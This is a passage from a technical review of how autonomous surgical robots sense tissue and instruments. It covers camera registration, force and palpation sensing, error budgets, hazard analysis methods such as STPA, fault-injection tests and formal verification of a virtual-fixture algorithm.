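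Ding and colleagues also ran a competition in which teams could train only on clean images. The leading teams averaged about 0.94 across blood, smoke and dim light, mostly by adding artificial versions of these disturbances to their training images. They could do this because they knew which disturbances to expect, and Ding and colleagues warn that the same robustness may not extend to unanticipated ones. The test also applied each disturbance separately, although a burst vessel and a hot instrument can produce blood and smoke together.

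Another approach is to clean up the image before labelling it. *LapaFM* (2026) describes software that removes computer-generated smoke. After removal, instrument labelling scores returned to 0.935 and 0.941 on two public datasets, not significantly different from the scores on smoke-free images. The software only partly restored polyp classification, probably because fine detail was lost. Real smoke seems harder to remove. *SurgiATM* (2025) reports only a moderate improvement in instrument labelling on frames from gallbladder operations that contained real smoke. A clearer picture could also mislead a surgeon if the software has filled in details that the smoke had hidden.

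Labelling blood is useful to a robot that has to stop bleeding. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) pumped artificial blood through pig spleens and trained software to outline the pools that formed around cuts. All the training images came from only two spleens. The software's estimate of the wound's location relied on the wound being roughly oval and lying horizontally across the image, which may not be true of a patient's injury.

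### Fitting a scan to a soft organ

A tumour inside the liver doesn't show on the camera, so the robot has to rely on a scan from before the operation. During the operation, the liver no longer matches the scan because surgeons inflate the abdomen with gas to make room for their instruments, breathing moves the liver back and forth, and the instruments press on it. The software has to work out where the liver is relative to the camera and how its shape has changed.

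Cui, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative-to-intraoperative Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Surgery via Latent-Grounded Correspondence Constraints*, tested nine registration methods that use a single camera image. They used 167 images from nine patients, training on eight patients and testing on the ninth. Their own method was the most accurate, but its estimates of the camera's position and orientation relative to the liver were off by about 42 mm and 46 degrees. The best earlier method was off by 67 mm and 62 degrees.

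The error at the tumour can be smaller than the error in the camera's position, because mistakes in position and angle can partly cancel out. One patient is also too few for a reliable average. Even so, errors of this size are far too large for a robot cutting around a tumour. The robot could leave part of the tumour behind or cut into a large vein that the scan had shown elsewhere.

Such an error is hard to notice. One of the nine methods produced a liver outline that overlapped the real one better than that of any other method except Cui and colleagues' own, yet its registration was off by 134 mm and 99 degrees. Different positions of a three-dimensional organ can produce almost the same outline on a flat image, so a surgeon checking the overlay on a screen might approve a badly wrong registration.

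Depth should help, since it gives the software a surface to fit and not just an outline. *PIVOTS* (2025) does this by matching the scanned liver to the part of its surface that the camera has reconstructed. But there is very little real data for training or testing such methods. The largest dataset the paper lists contains 112 examples from a phantom. Data from real livers come from one pig liver in 12 shapes, four surgical patients, and ten people whose livers moved only through breathing.

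For this reason, *PIVOTS* trains on simulated organs. The forces on a liver during surgery are extremely hard to measure and its stiffness varies between patients, so the simulation picks the stiffness at random from a tenfold range. Developers can generate as many examples as they want and know the organ's true shape at every point. With so few real cases, it is harder to tell how well the simulation represents a diseased or scarred liver.

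After finding the organ, the software has to track it. *LapaTrack-3D* (2026) describes a tracker that copes with fast movement, changing light and an organ that leaves the camera's view and returns. Changes in the organ's shape and severe loss of visibility from blood or fog remain unsolved problems.

### Tracking the robot's own instruments

The motors of a da Vinci robot sit outside the patient and move the instrument tips through cables. Sensors on the motor side measure how far each motor has turned, and software uses those measurements to calculate the position of the tip. Cables stretch under load and slacken with wear, so the calculated position can drift from the real one. An error of a few millimetres could make the robot close a clip beside a bleeding vessel instead of on it.

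A surgeon using the da Vinci barely notices this drift because they watch the instrument tip on the screen and correct its position by hand. A robot that moves by itself must make the same correction, usually by finding its instruments in the camera image. Fan and colleagues trained software to mark nine points on two instruments.

Their test is a poor guide to how well this would work in a new operation. They split their 2,529 labelled frames at random, so frames from the same recording could end up in both the training set and the test set. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, which makes such a test easier than one on a new recording. The software also converts image distances to millimetres by assuming that the instrument and the tissue are at about the same depth, which is false when the robot lifts the instrument.

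The software assigns a confidence value to each point. If the value for the main point falls below 0.6, the robot switches to a nearby point on the same instrument. This is meant for cases where blood, smoke or a change in lighting lowers the confidence. Switching helps when a drop of blood covers one point, but thick smoke or pooled blood could obscure the whole tip when a robot treating a bleeding organ most needs an accurate position.

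### Why bone is easier

Six numbers describe the position of a rigid object such as a bone, three for its location and three for its angle. Software can use them to calculate where every point of the bone is, including the parts that are out of view. A liver changes shape, so *PIVOTS* has to predict a separate movement for each of thousands of points.

Bone can also hold markers firmly. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 21 knee replacements in which an optical tracker followed the thigh bone, shin bone and cutting tool. Cho and colleagues describe the failure modes of this kind of tracking as clear. For example, if someone steps between the tracker and the markers, the signal disappears and the robot can stop. A depth estimate from a wet liver can be wrong without any such warning.

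The surgeon has to make extra holes in healthy bone to attach the markers, and the hospital needs tracking equipment. If a marker loosens or is knocked, the whole plan moves with it. Registering bone to X-ray images avoids the markers, but Cho and colleagues report that even sophisticated systems commonly have errors above clinically acceptable limits. Robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking the registration, so an unnoticed error carries over to the position of an implant or drill. An automatic check developed in 2015 failed in more than 6% of cases.

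Accurate tracking also doesn't guarantee a correct cut. Lu and colleagues' learned controller had the tracked positions of the bones and the tool, but its success rate averaged 86% in seven bench trials on an artificial knee.

Soft tissue remains the harder problem for autonomous robots. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) note in *At the cutting edge* that most of those cleared by the FDA are for hard tissue and generally perform simpler manipulation than soft-tissue surgery requires.

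### Workarounds and their costs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research robot that sews intestine, uses markers that show up in near-infrared light. Khanna and colleagues explain that its software uses these markers and the camera image to find where the stitches should go and to follow the tissue as it moves. The markers can stand out where ordinary colours do not, but someone has to attach them, which takes time and access to the tissue. The software also has to estimate how the tissue moves between markers. Song, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SurgAM*, argue that robots relying on markers or a plan made before surgery are vulnerable to unexpected changes in the tissue.

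A fluorescent dye can make a whole tumour glow without anything being attached to it. *Towards Fluorescence-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy on Novel Tissue-Mimicking Hydrogel Phantoms* (2025) describes a test on four artificial kidneys. Software outlined the tumour in the flat near-infrared image with an average Dice score of 0.967. When it transferred the outline to a three-dimensional surface, the average fell to 0.796, with a lowest score of 0.697. Small errors in the outline, the calibration between cameras and the conversion to points in space caused the drop.

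This result came from favourable conditions, with each kidney glued to a holder and the camera directly above the tumour. *LapaTrack-3D* lists fluorescence imaging among the conditions its organ tracker can't yet handle, so a robot that switched to fluorescence to find a tumour might lose track of the organ.

Structured light compensates for the shortage of landmarks on smooth tissue. A projector casts a known pattern onto the surface, and software calculates depth from how the pattern bends. *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) reports an average error of 3.70 mm on phantoms, or about 3% of the distance. Nobody has yet tested this system with blood, wet reflections or moving tissue. Glare may be a serious problem, since it stopped the structured-light scanner that provided Aich and colleagues' reference data from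 reading the surface. The projector also has to fit into a narrow instrument alongside the camera.

The software can also repeat the registration during the operation. *LapaTrack-3D* suggests doing this periodically to correct for changes in the organ's shape and to recover after fog. Repeating the registration takes computing time, and the quality of the result is limited by the registration method. New X-ray or CT images give more reliable information about the inside of the body, but they expose the patient to more radiation and may interrupt the operation. With either method, the organ can move again before the next update.

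All these methods locate only what light or a scan can reach. Force sensors and imaging just below the tissue surface can add information that a camera lacks. Khanna and colleagues point out that any sensor that enters the body has to be very small and survive sterilisation, temperature changes and electrical currents.

### An error budget

Engineers combine the separate errors in an error budget to decide how far a tool should stay from a delicate structure. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any particular robot.

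| Source of error | Assumed size |
|---|---|
| Calibration between camera and arm | 1.0 mm |
| Depth | 0.7 mm |
| Registration | 1.5 mm |
| Position of the instrument tip | 1.0 mm |

If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out. Engineers then square them, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.0² + 0.7² + 1.5² + 1.0²) ≈ 2.2 mm

If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 4.2 mm. If a vessel lies 4 mm from the planned cut, the blade would miss it by 1.8 mm under the first sum but cut into it under the second.

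Delay adds to both figures. If tissue moves at 10 mm per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds between the camera image and the robot's movement adds 1 mm, which raises the totals to 3.2 mm and 5.2 mm. Labelling accounts for only a small part of such a delay. The largest model tested by de Jong and colleagues took about 13 milliseconds per frame, though on a powerful data-centre processor. The camera, the other calculations and the arm add their own delays.

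The actual error can exceed the smaller total. If each figure in the table is a standard deviation in the direction of the vessel, and the errors follow a bell curve, the combined error will exceed 4 mm in that direction about 3% of the time. If the delay has already used up 1 mm of the gap, the chance of crossing the remaining 3 mm is about 8%. A mathematical proof that a robot will stay clear of a vessel must assume a limit on these errors, and it doesn't apply when they exceed that limit.

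The budget is also sensitive to the assumed depth error of 0.7 mm, which is realistic for a ruler on a table. Replacing it with the root-mean-square error of 5.3 mm from *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* raises the total, assuming independent errors, from 2.2 mm to 5.7 mm before adding any error from delay. By that calculation, a robot with this camera would have no safe margin beside the vessel even if its other errors were small.

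### From the bench to a live operation

Treating the errors as independent probably underestimates the total error in a live operation. When a vessel bursts, blood can spoil the depth estimate, the labels and the instrument tracking at once. Errors also pass from step to step, because a method like *PIVOTS* fits the scan to a surface built from the software's own depth estimates. Related errors may not add up to the worst case, but they can't be counted on to cancel out. Bench studies that measure each step separately provide little evidence of how often several fail together.

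Bench accuracy doesn't directly predict the risk of injury. A 3 mm error might be harmless in the middle of the liver but cause the robot to cut a bile duct at its edge. A surgeon may also notice a wrong label and stop the robot in time. An average error doesn't show how often rare, large mistakes occur, and four phantoms or one test patient are too few to find out.

Aich and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons with measurements from live surgery. They collected 90 video sequences from sinus operations, in which a sensor recorded the camera's path to within 1 mm, and tested how well software could reconstruct that path from the video alone. Their method had an average error of 16.4, compared with 20.2 for the best earlier method. They describe the errors as substantial but give no unit, so the figures can't be compared with a safety margin in millimetres.

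Some of the largest errors occurred when the surgeon pulled the camera out of the nose, so the average error is higher than it would be for tracking inside the sinus alone. However, the researchers also rotated and rescaled each calculated path to fit the true one before measuring the error. This lowers the measured error, and a robot in an operating room could not do it because it would have no true path to fit.

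Such recordings are rare because tracking hardware is difficult to add to an operating room without disrupting the surgery, and because of rules that protect patients. Aich and colleagues worked with the device maker Stryker for several years to obtain theirs. Their sensor tracked the camera but not the tissue, so even this dataset doesn't include the true distance to a wet, moving surface during an operation.

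## Laboratory measurements of touch and of what lies below the surface

A camera shows the surface of an organ, but not how hard an instrument is pulling on it or what lies a few millimetres below. In open surgery, surgeons feel both with their fingers. At a robot's console, they usually have to judge force by watching the tissue stretch. This works less well for steady pulls and for tissue already under tension, as Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues note in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* (2025).

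An autonomous robot guided only by images has the same difficulty. Tissues that look alike can differ in stiffness. *Initial experience of a novel surgical assist robot "Saroa"* describes forceps moving from the bladder to the prostate with their jaws held at a constant opening. The grip force changed significantly, although the boundary between the two organs is hard to see.

### How much force is too much

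One newton (N) is roughly the weight of 100 grams. Published limits on how much force tissue can safely take vary widely. *Can you feel the force just right?* cites animal experiments in which suturing forces below 2 N were safe for most tissues, and others that suggest a limit of 2.5 to 5 N for a pig's large intestine. *The development of tissue handling skills is sufficient and comparable after training* cites damage to liver at a grasping force of 1 N and to intestine at 20 N. In *How Safe Are the Laparoscopic and Robotic Graspers?*, graspers squeezed one pig's bowel at maximum force for five minutes and caused only reversible inflammation.

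Some of this disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. A thread applies the same force to a much smaller area than a wide jaw does. But organs also differ, so one limit for the whole abdomen would be too strict for bowel or too loose for liver. A robot with organ-specific limits would apply the wrong one if its software mislabelled an organ.

### Ways to measure force

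*Force Sensing in Robot-assisted Keyhole Endoscopy* (Hadi Hosseinabadi and Salcudean, 2021) reviews 110 papers from 2011 to 2020. The table combines its comparison of sensor positions with points from later studies.

| Source of the reading | Main errors | Practical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor in the jaws | Electrical noise | Size, sterilisation, heat, cost |
| Sensor in the shaft, inside the body | Cable tension; weak readings along the shaft; no separate grip reading | Sterilisation and sealing against fluid |
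| Sensor outside the body | Friction at the entry port, weight of the instrument, friction in its mechanism | Looser limits on size and sterilisation |
| Motor signals | Friction, slack and stretch in the cables | No new hardware, but the software needs an accurate model of each robot |
| Camera images | Wrong depth, hidden tissue, unknown stiffness | No new hardware, but slow processing |

A sensor in the jaws gives the most accurate readings because it touches the tissue, but it has to fit in an instrument less than 10 mm wide and work beside tools that cut with high-voltage current. Hospitals usually sterilise instruments with steam at 120 to 135 °C for 15 to 30 minutes, which can destroy electronics and the glue that holds them. They also discard instruments after 10 to 15 uses, so an expensive sensor is hard to justify. According to *Hall Effect-Based Tactile Force Detection Sensor for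 Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026), the problem of measuring reliably at the jaw surface is still unsolved.

Moving the sensor outside the body avoids most of these limits, but the reading then includes friction where the instrument slides through its entry port. If the instrument pulls tissue towards the port with 2 N and the friction is 1 N, the outside sensor reads 3 N. When the robot starts to ease off, the friction reverses and the reading drops to 1 N, although the pull on the tissue has hardly changed. A sensor at the robot's wrist also registers the instrument's weight, which software has to subtract, as *An Experimental Modular Instrument With a Haptic Feedback Framework* (2026) explains.

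Force can be estimated from a robot's motor signals without an extra sensor. In *Smart Force Sensing in Robot Surgery Utilising the Back Electromotive Force*, Chabot, Schouten and colleagues (2025) used the voltage that a turning motor generates, which let them remove sensors from the sterile area. But methods that work on one robot may be less accurate on another. Vanderbilt University's *An effectiveness study across baseline and learning based force estimation methods* (2025) reports larger errors on a newer research version of the da Vinci than on an older one.

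### Bench tests of force sensing

In *Shaft-integrated Force Sensing with Transformer-based Dynamics Compensation for Telesurgery* (2026), Yang, Boone and colleagues fitted a commercial force sensor into the shaft of a da Vinci forceps. They trained software to estimate force from the sensor's readings and the robot's motor signals. The robot then pulled on a spring and pressed on silicone pads while a separate sensor recorded the true force. The root-mean-square error was under 0.1 N sideways and 0.20 N along the shaft. Software that used motor signals alone had errors of 0.23 to 0.35 N.

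The weak point was cable tension, because the cables that move the jaws run through the shaft and compress it. Forces at the tip stayed below 5 N, but the compression exceeded the sensor's normal range of 25 N and came within 15 N of its overload limit. Under heavy loads, the estimated force along the shaft sometimes levelled off while the true force kept rising, so a robot relying on the estimate could keep pulling because the reading looked acceptable.

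Live use would also be harder than the test. The software smoothed its output over 0.71 seconds, using readings from before and after each moment, so a robot would have to wait about a third of a second to get the same quality. In tests with a person at the controls, Yang, Boone and colleagues corrected the zero point while the instrument hung still in the air, which a robot can't do once it is holding tissue.

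Force estimates from images are less accurate so far. In *Object-Centered Reconstruction for Vision-Based 3D Force Estimation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a two-lens camera to track how tissue stretched and trained software to convert the stretching into force. On pieces of pig colon, the average error was 1.30 N, but 2.23 N along the length of the bowel, which exceeds the 2 N limit some experiments suggest for total force.

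The system produced only about one estimate per second, because calculating depth was slow. It also assumed that the whole piece of tissue was visible at the start. The colon data came from two samples cut from a single section of bowel, and differences in thickness or stiffness would change how far tissue stretches for a given pull. Zhang and colleagues also ran the software on video from an operation on a patient. The estimates rose and fell with the visible pulling, but the researchers had no force sensor readings to check them against.

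*Exploring video recognition models for force estimation in small bowel surgical retractions* (Wang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of about 0.32 N when estimating force from video, for pulls of up to 5 N. The test used 50 videos of a silicone bowel. The instrument never hid the bowel and never pulled towards or away from the camera, the direction in which a single-lens image gives the least information. The result shows that video contains useful information about force, but not that a robot could rely on those estimates when blood or an instrument blocks the view.

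### Does sensing force make a robot safer?

*Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned controllers, one trained with force readings and one without. Both learned from recordings of an expert lifting a flap of silicone 60 times with a da Vinci research robot. Each controller then made 50 attempts on the silicone used in training and 50 on a sample that looked identical but was almost three times as stiff.

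| Sample and controller | Successful attempts | Average force | Highest force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with force readings | 76% | 0.29 N | 6.65 N |
| Familiar, without | 26% | 0.47 N | 7.08 N |
| Stiffer, with force readings | 70% | 0.40 N | 7.62 N |
| Stiffer, without | 20% | 0.84 N | 8.68 N |

The measured reductions in force, 38% on the familiar sample and 52% on the stiffer one, are smaller than those given in the abstract, which are 62% and an order of magnitude. On the familiar sample, the two controllers used almost the same average force in successful attempts (0.26 N and 0.28 N), so most of the difference came from failed attempts. Force readings probably helped the robot detect contact and open its jaws at the right moment to grasp the flap, as Abdelaal and colleagues suggest.

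Force readings did little to prevent peaks in force. Both controllers sometimes exceeded 6 N, several times the stricter limits for tissue. The expert succeeded on every attempt, with an average force of 0.14 N. An attempt counted as a failure if the robot damaged the sample, missed the flap or dropped it, so the success rates don't show how often it tore the silicone. The force sensor sat under the sample, where a surgeon could not place one in a patient.

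A robot can also control force directly. *Automatic Tissue Traction Using Miniature Force-Sensing Forceps for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2024) describes forceps that measure gripping and pulling forces. A robot used them to hold animal tissue, removed from the body, under tension during cutting. According to Khanna and colleagues, the suturing robot STAR has a force sensor to keep its thread at a suitable tension.

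### Force feedback on the market

The da Vinci 5, launched in the United States in 2024, has optional instruments with force sensors near the tips. The robot reproduces the push and pull in the hand controls of the surgeon, who still makes every movement. This feedback doesn't set a force limit for an autonomous controller, although Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that their controller could use readings from such instruments.

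In 444 chest operations with the da Vinci 5, Kneuertz and colleagues found a median force of 1.79 N with force feedback off and 1.32 N on the highest setting. Surgeons chose the settings themselves, so other differences between the operations may explain part of the gap. Some of the researchers work for Intuitive, and the study did not cover patients' outcomes.

The readings do not include how hard the jaws squeeze. *Initial Experience with the Saroa Surgical System in Robot-Assisted Hysterectomy* explains that the Saroa robot provides this information by measuring the air pressure that closes its jaws.

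The da Vinci 5's highest force readings are also hard to interpret. Kneuertz and colleagues state that the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 N, but *Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) reports median peaks of 36 N without feedback and 10 N with medium feedback, taken from the robot's logs of rectal operations. Neither study explains this discrepancy. An engineer would need to find out what the readings above 6.5 N mean before using these logs to set a robot's force limit.

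### Feeling for hidden structures

Surgeons press on tissue to find lumps and vessels, which is called palpation. A robot can do the same by pressing with a probe and comparing the force with the depth of the dent. For a probe with a round tip pressed slowly into soft material, the relation is approximately

*F* = *k* × *d* × √*d*

where *F* is the force, *d* is the depth of the dent and *k* increases with the stiffness of the tissue. A higher *k* in one spot suggests something hard below.

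The stiffness estimate is sensitive to errors in depth. Suppose the robot assumes a dent of 4 mm, but breathing has moved the organ 1 mm away and the real dent is 3 mm. The tissue will then seem about 35% softer than it is, which could hide a lump. *Autonomous Ergodic Robotic Palpation for Elastic Mapping of Curved Soft Tissues* (Beber, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that estimates depth and stiffness together from the force and the probe's movement, so it does not rely on a known surface position. The robot then builds a stiffness map and spends more time where the map is uncertain or the tissue seems hard. The team tested it on curved silicone phantoms, not on breathing animals.

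Many palpation tests use targets that are easy to feel. *MiniTac* (2024) describes an 8 mm sensor that found metal balls in soft silicone by pressing with about 10 N, far more than some published limits for delicate organs. *SeeBelow* (2024) used rigid 3D-printed tumours, but a real tumour may differ much less in stiffness from the surrounding tissue. Palpation can also be slow. In *Toward Artificial Palpation* (2025), a robot took 20 minutes to collect data from each artificial breast.

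When a robot is about to cut, missing a vessel is worse than detecting one that isn't there. In *Toward Trustworthy Robot-Assisted Sliding Palpation for Shallow Vessel Localisation*, Blaszyk, Fan and colleagues (2026) slid a soft sensor over artificial vessels in silicone and in raw meat, where they lay at nominal depths of up to 30 mm. A camera inside recorded how the sensor's skin deformed. Software trained in simulation located the vessels with an average error of about 1.2 mm in silicone and 5.5 mm in meat.

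Those averages measure only how far each predicted piece of vessel lies from a real one, so a vessel that the software misses completely adds nothing to the error. Blaszyk and colleagues also set the software to prioritise avoiding false alarms over finding every vessel. This may suit the main use they intend, in which a clinician checks a map of veins before inserting a needle. A robot that used the map to avoid bleeding would need the opposite setting and a test that counted missed vessels.

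### Ultrasound, light and sound

An ultrasound scanner sends sound into tissue and calculates depth from the time the echoes take to return. Blaszyk and colleagues call ultrasound the clinical gold standard for finding both shallow and deep vessels during an operation. Higher frequencies show finer detail but fade sooner. At 10 MHz the wavelength in soft tissue is about 0.15 mm, which limits the detail, and an echo from 3 cm down returns with roughly a thousandth of its original power.

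Ultrasound can misplace structures in depth because scanners usually assume that sound travels at 1,540 metres per second, whereas in fat it travels at about 1,450. A vessel under 30 mm of fat would therefore appear about 2 mm too deep, and a robot cutting towards it would reach it sooner than expected. The probe also has to touch the tissue and can push it out of position. Gas and bone block the view.

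Near-infrared light passes through skin better than visible light does and can show veins close to the surface. Blaszyk and colleagues list one near-infrared system that identified vessels in living people with 87% accuracy. Optical coherence tomography, which builds an image from reflected light, can resolve details of about a hundredth of a millimetre but reaches only 1 or 2 mm into most tissue. It could show the layers of a bowel wall, but not a tumour deep in the liver.

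A microphone can pick up the vibrations that travel along an instrument when it touches or rubs against tissue. Friebe (2025), in *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery*, explains that these signals can reveal stiffness, surface texture and even the sound of blood flow. The microphone stays outside the body, so it avoids the size and wiring problems of a sensor at the tip. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted interventions* reports first attempts to use the method with robotic arms to distinguish surfaces and monitor procedures inside blood vessels. The method registers contact and changes in contact, but it doesn't produce an image or measure how deep a hidden vessel lies.

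### When sensors disagree

Adding a force sensor gives a robot information that doesn't depend on a clear view, but it creates a new problem when the sensor and camera readings differ. For example, a shaft sensor might read 1 N while the camera-based estimate is 5 N. If their typical errors are 0.2 N and 1.3 N, as in the bench tests above, a standard weighted average gives about 1.1 N because the more precise sensor gets much more weight, and the robot would keep pulling.

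The 4 N gap between the readings matters more than their average. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 400 readings. A fault is more likely, such as a shaft sensor that has reached its limit. A cautiously designed robot would compare the readings before averaging them, stop increasing the pull if the gap persisted, and alert the surgeon. Letting go isn't always safe, since the instrument might be holding a bleeding vessel closed.

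Published systems handle unexpected readings in opposite ways. When a new measurement differs too much from the prediction, Beber and colleagues' software assigns more uncertainty to the old estimate, so the new reading counts for more. This helps the probe respond quickly when it crosses a hard lump. When Wang and colleagues prepared their training data, they replaced any force reading more than 1.5 times the previous one with an average of the neighbouring readings, because they knew the robot's movements couldn't cause such a jump.

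Each rule makes sense in laboratory tests, where researchers know what to expect. In a patient, a sudden jump in the signal could come from electrical interference or from an instrument catching on a vessel. A robot using the first rule would react to the interference, and one using the second would filter out the sign that the instrument had caught.

The controllers tested by Abdelaal and colleagues and the software built by Yang, Boone and colleagues each feed all their signals into one learned system, with no separate check for conflicting signals. The weight given to each signal is learned from training data. Yang, Boone and colleagues found that their software relied mainly on the shaft sensor for sideways forces and on the motors for forces along the shaft, so it had little backup in either direction if the main source failed.

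Two sensors can also fail together. An instrument that cuts with electric current produces smoke, which obscures the camera's view, and its current and heat can disturb common types of force sensor. The readings might then agree and still be wrong.

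## Hazard analysis and mathematical proof

Before a robot is used on tissue, engineers can also carry out a hazard analysis, which lists the ways a patient could be harmed, including by combinations of errors, so that designers can add safeguards. Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a model of the robot never enters a forbidden state, such as having its blade inside an artery.

### Failure modes and fault trees

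Traditional hazard analysis focuses mainly on things that break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail and what would follow. For example, the cable that opens a pair of robotic scissors might snap, leaving the blades shut on the tissue until the surgeon frees them by hand. Engineers usually score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the highest scores first.

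A fault tree starts from the injury and works back to its causes. Suppose a robot that removes gallbladders cuts the wrong duct only if its software mislabels the duct and the supervising surgeon misses the mistake. If the software mislabels the duct in 1 operation in 100 and the surgeon misses 1 mistake in 10, the predicted rate is 1 wrong cut in 1,000 operations. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If smoke both causes the software to mislabel the duct and hides the duct from the surgeon, the true rate could be close to 1 in 100.

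Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, point out that traditional hazard analysis methods focus on failed components and human errors, and often neglect complex software errors and unsafe interactions between components. This is a serious gap for autonomous robots because, for example, wet tissue can cause a wrong depth estimate even when the camera, software and motors are all working as designed.

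### STPA: dangerous commands from a working machine

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), a hazard analysis of a robot for breast imaging, explains that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly.

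Engineers first identify the accidents to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the machine as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller sends commands, receives feedback and keeps a record of the state of what it controls, known in STPA as the process model. For every command, the engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to continue it for the wrong length of time. They then look for what could cause these unsafe commands or omissions and write safety requirements to prevent them.

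In gallbladder surgery, for example, a robot given the command "cut" must clip the cystic duct before cutting it and must spare the common bile duct.

| Problem with the command | Example | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The blades close on the common bile duct | A severed main duct |
| Not given when needed | The robot clips the cystic duct but never cuts it | A longer operation |
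| Given too early | The robot cuts before the clips are closed | A bile leak |
| Given too late | The robot cuts after the tissue has moved | Injury to whatever is now between the blades |
| Stopped too soon | The blades close only halfway | A partly cut duct that tears |

Suppose the software correctly locates the cystic duct in a camera image. Another instrument then pulls on the gallbladder to stretch the tissue, which draws the common bile duct to where the cystic duct was. The software still has the old location in its process model, so it sends the command to cut. The scissors and camera work and the program runs as written, so an FMEA that covered only broken parts would miss this hazard.

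The design lacks a check that the stored location is still correct. An engineer could turn this finding into a safety requirement: *the robot may close the blades only if it has identified both ducts in an image taken since the tissue last moved. Otherwise it must keep the blades open, hold still and alert the surgeon.* Testers could check this by moving the ducts in a phantom just before the cut.

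The requirement also rules out labelling software like de Jong and colleagues', which doesn't distinguish the two ducts.

STPA doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, and it can't guarantee that the engineers have thought of every situation. Its results depend on how well they understand both the operation and the machine.

### Testing a surgical robot with deliberate faults

Alemzadeh, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to the RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for teleoperated surgery. The RAVEN II makes no surgical decisions, but an autonomous controller would also have to send its commands through similar software, motors and brakes. In 2,146 experiments, the team simulated 45 scenarios from the analysis by inserting faults into the control software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement.

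The robot already had some runtime monitors, which check a machine while it works and stop it if something leaves its permitted range. One monitor checked for excessive motor commands. Another, called a watchdog, applied the brakes if the control software stopped sending a regular pulse.

| Fault inserted | Result |
|---|---|
| A constant wrong command to the motors | Both arms jumped abruptly and their cables broke |
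| Motor speed sometimes read as zero during start-up | An instrument hit the floor of the surgical field |
| Wrong motor position | The motor-command monitor stopped the robot |
| A false report that the hardware was in emergency stop | The software stopped sending the watchdog pulse, which triggered a real emergency stop |

Of the 23 scenarios that involved corrupted console inputs or faulty control calculations, the motor-command monitor caught nine. Six caused unintended movements, collisions or cable damage. In another 17 scenarios, communication faults made the robot freeze, refuse to start or become unavailable in some other way. Freezing can also harm a patient, for example if an instrument is gripping tissue.

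The robot's original specification required the safety processor to use hardware feedback to monitor the motors and brakes. Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the version they tested had no such monitoring. It also had no monitor for the start-up phase, when the arms move into position by themselves. Even with a good safety requirement, someone therefore has to check that the finished machine meets it.

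These results don't give a failure rate. The researchers chose the faults, and most of them either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it had fully recorded the effect. The monitors were also designed to detect mechanical and electrical problems. A limit on motor commands can catch a sudden jump, but a slow, smooth cut through the wrong duct would stay within that limit. To catch that mistake, a monitor would need data on the duct's location, which again depends on sensing.

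### Virtual fixtures and a flaw in one of them

A virtual fixture can keep the tool away from anatomy that the surgeon wants to protect. In *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020), Li, Gordon and colleagues built fixtures from detailed three-dimensional models of anatomy. Their software could check a model of almost a million triangles 180 times per second. In skull-cutting experiments with a teleoperated da Vinci research robot, the fixture significantly improved cutting-path accuracy and depth control.

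Russell Taylor, who worked on that study, argues in a commentary published with *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) that human–robot teams need patient-specific models to keep the robot within protective boundaries. Cho and colleagues note that these boundaries work only if the robot is accurately registered to the patient.

The boundary software itself can also contain errors. In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (2013), Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues examined a robot for surgery at the base of the skull, which holds the tool together with the surgeon. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a safe region with flat planes. The robot slows the tool as it approaches a plane and is meant to stop it there.

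In the developers' early experiments, the boundary held, but the tool became sluggish near a plane even when the surgeon moved it away. They therefore designed a new algorithm that resisted only movement towards the plane. They noticed an irregularity in the calculation where planes met at sharp angles, but didn't know whether it mattered in practice.

Kouskoulas and colleagues used formal verification to study the new algorithm. This method requires a mathematical model of the software and the physics, an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the model always satisfies that statement. They wanted to prove that a tool starting on the safe side of every plane stays there, however the surgeon moves it. Unlike testing, such a proof covers every movement the model allows.

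The team found the first problem while building the model. The robot can take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and a fast tool could cross the whole slow zone in that time. At 200 mm per second, for example, it would travel about 3.6 mm. The team changed the algorithm to predict the tool's path during the delay and slow the tool in advance.

They could then prove that the algorithm was safe for one plane, but the proof failed for several. The algorithm corrected the tool's velocity for each plane in turn, so where two planes met at a sharp angle, the correction for one could push the tool across the other. The tool could then slip out through the edge between them, which was the irregularity the developers had noticed.

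The team solved this by reducing the tool's speed without changing its direction, so that a correction for one plane could not undo the correction for another. They proved the new design safe for any number of planes at any angle. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) introduces the method with a simpler version for a single boundary.

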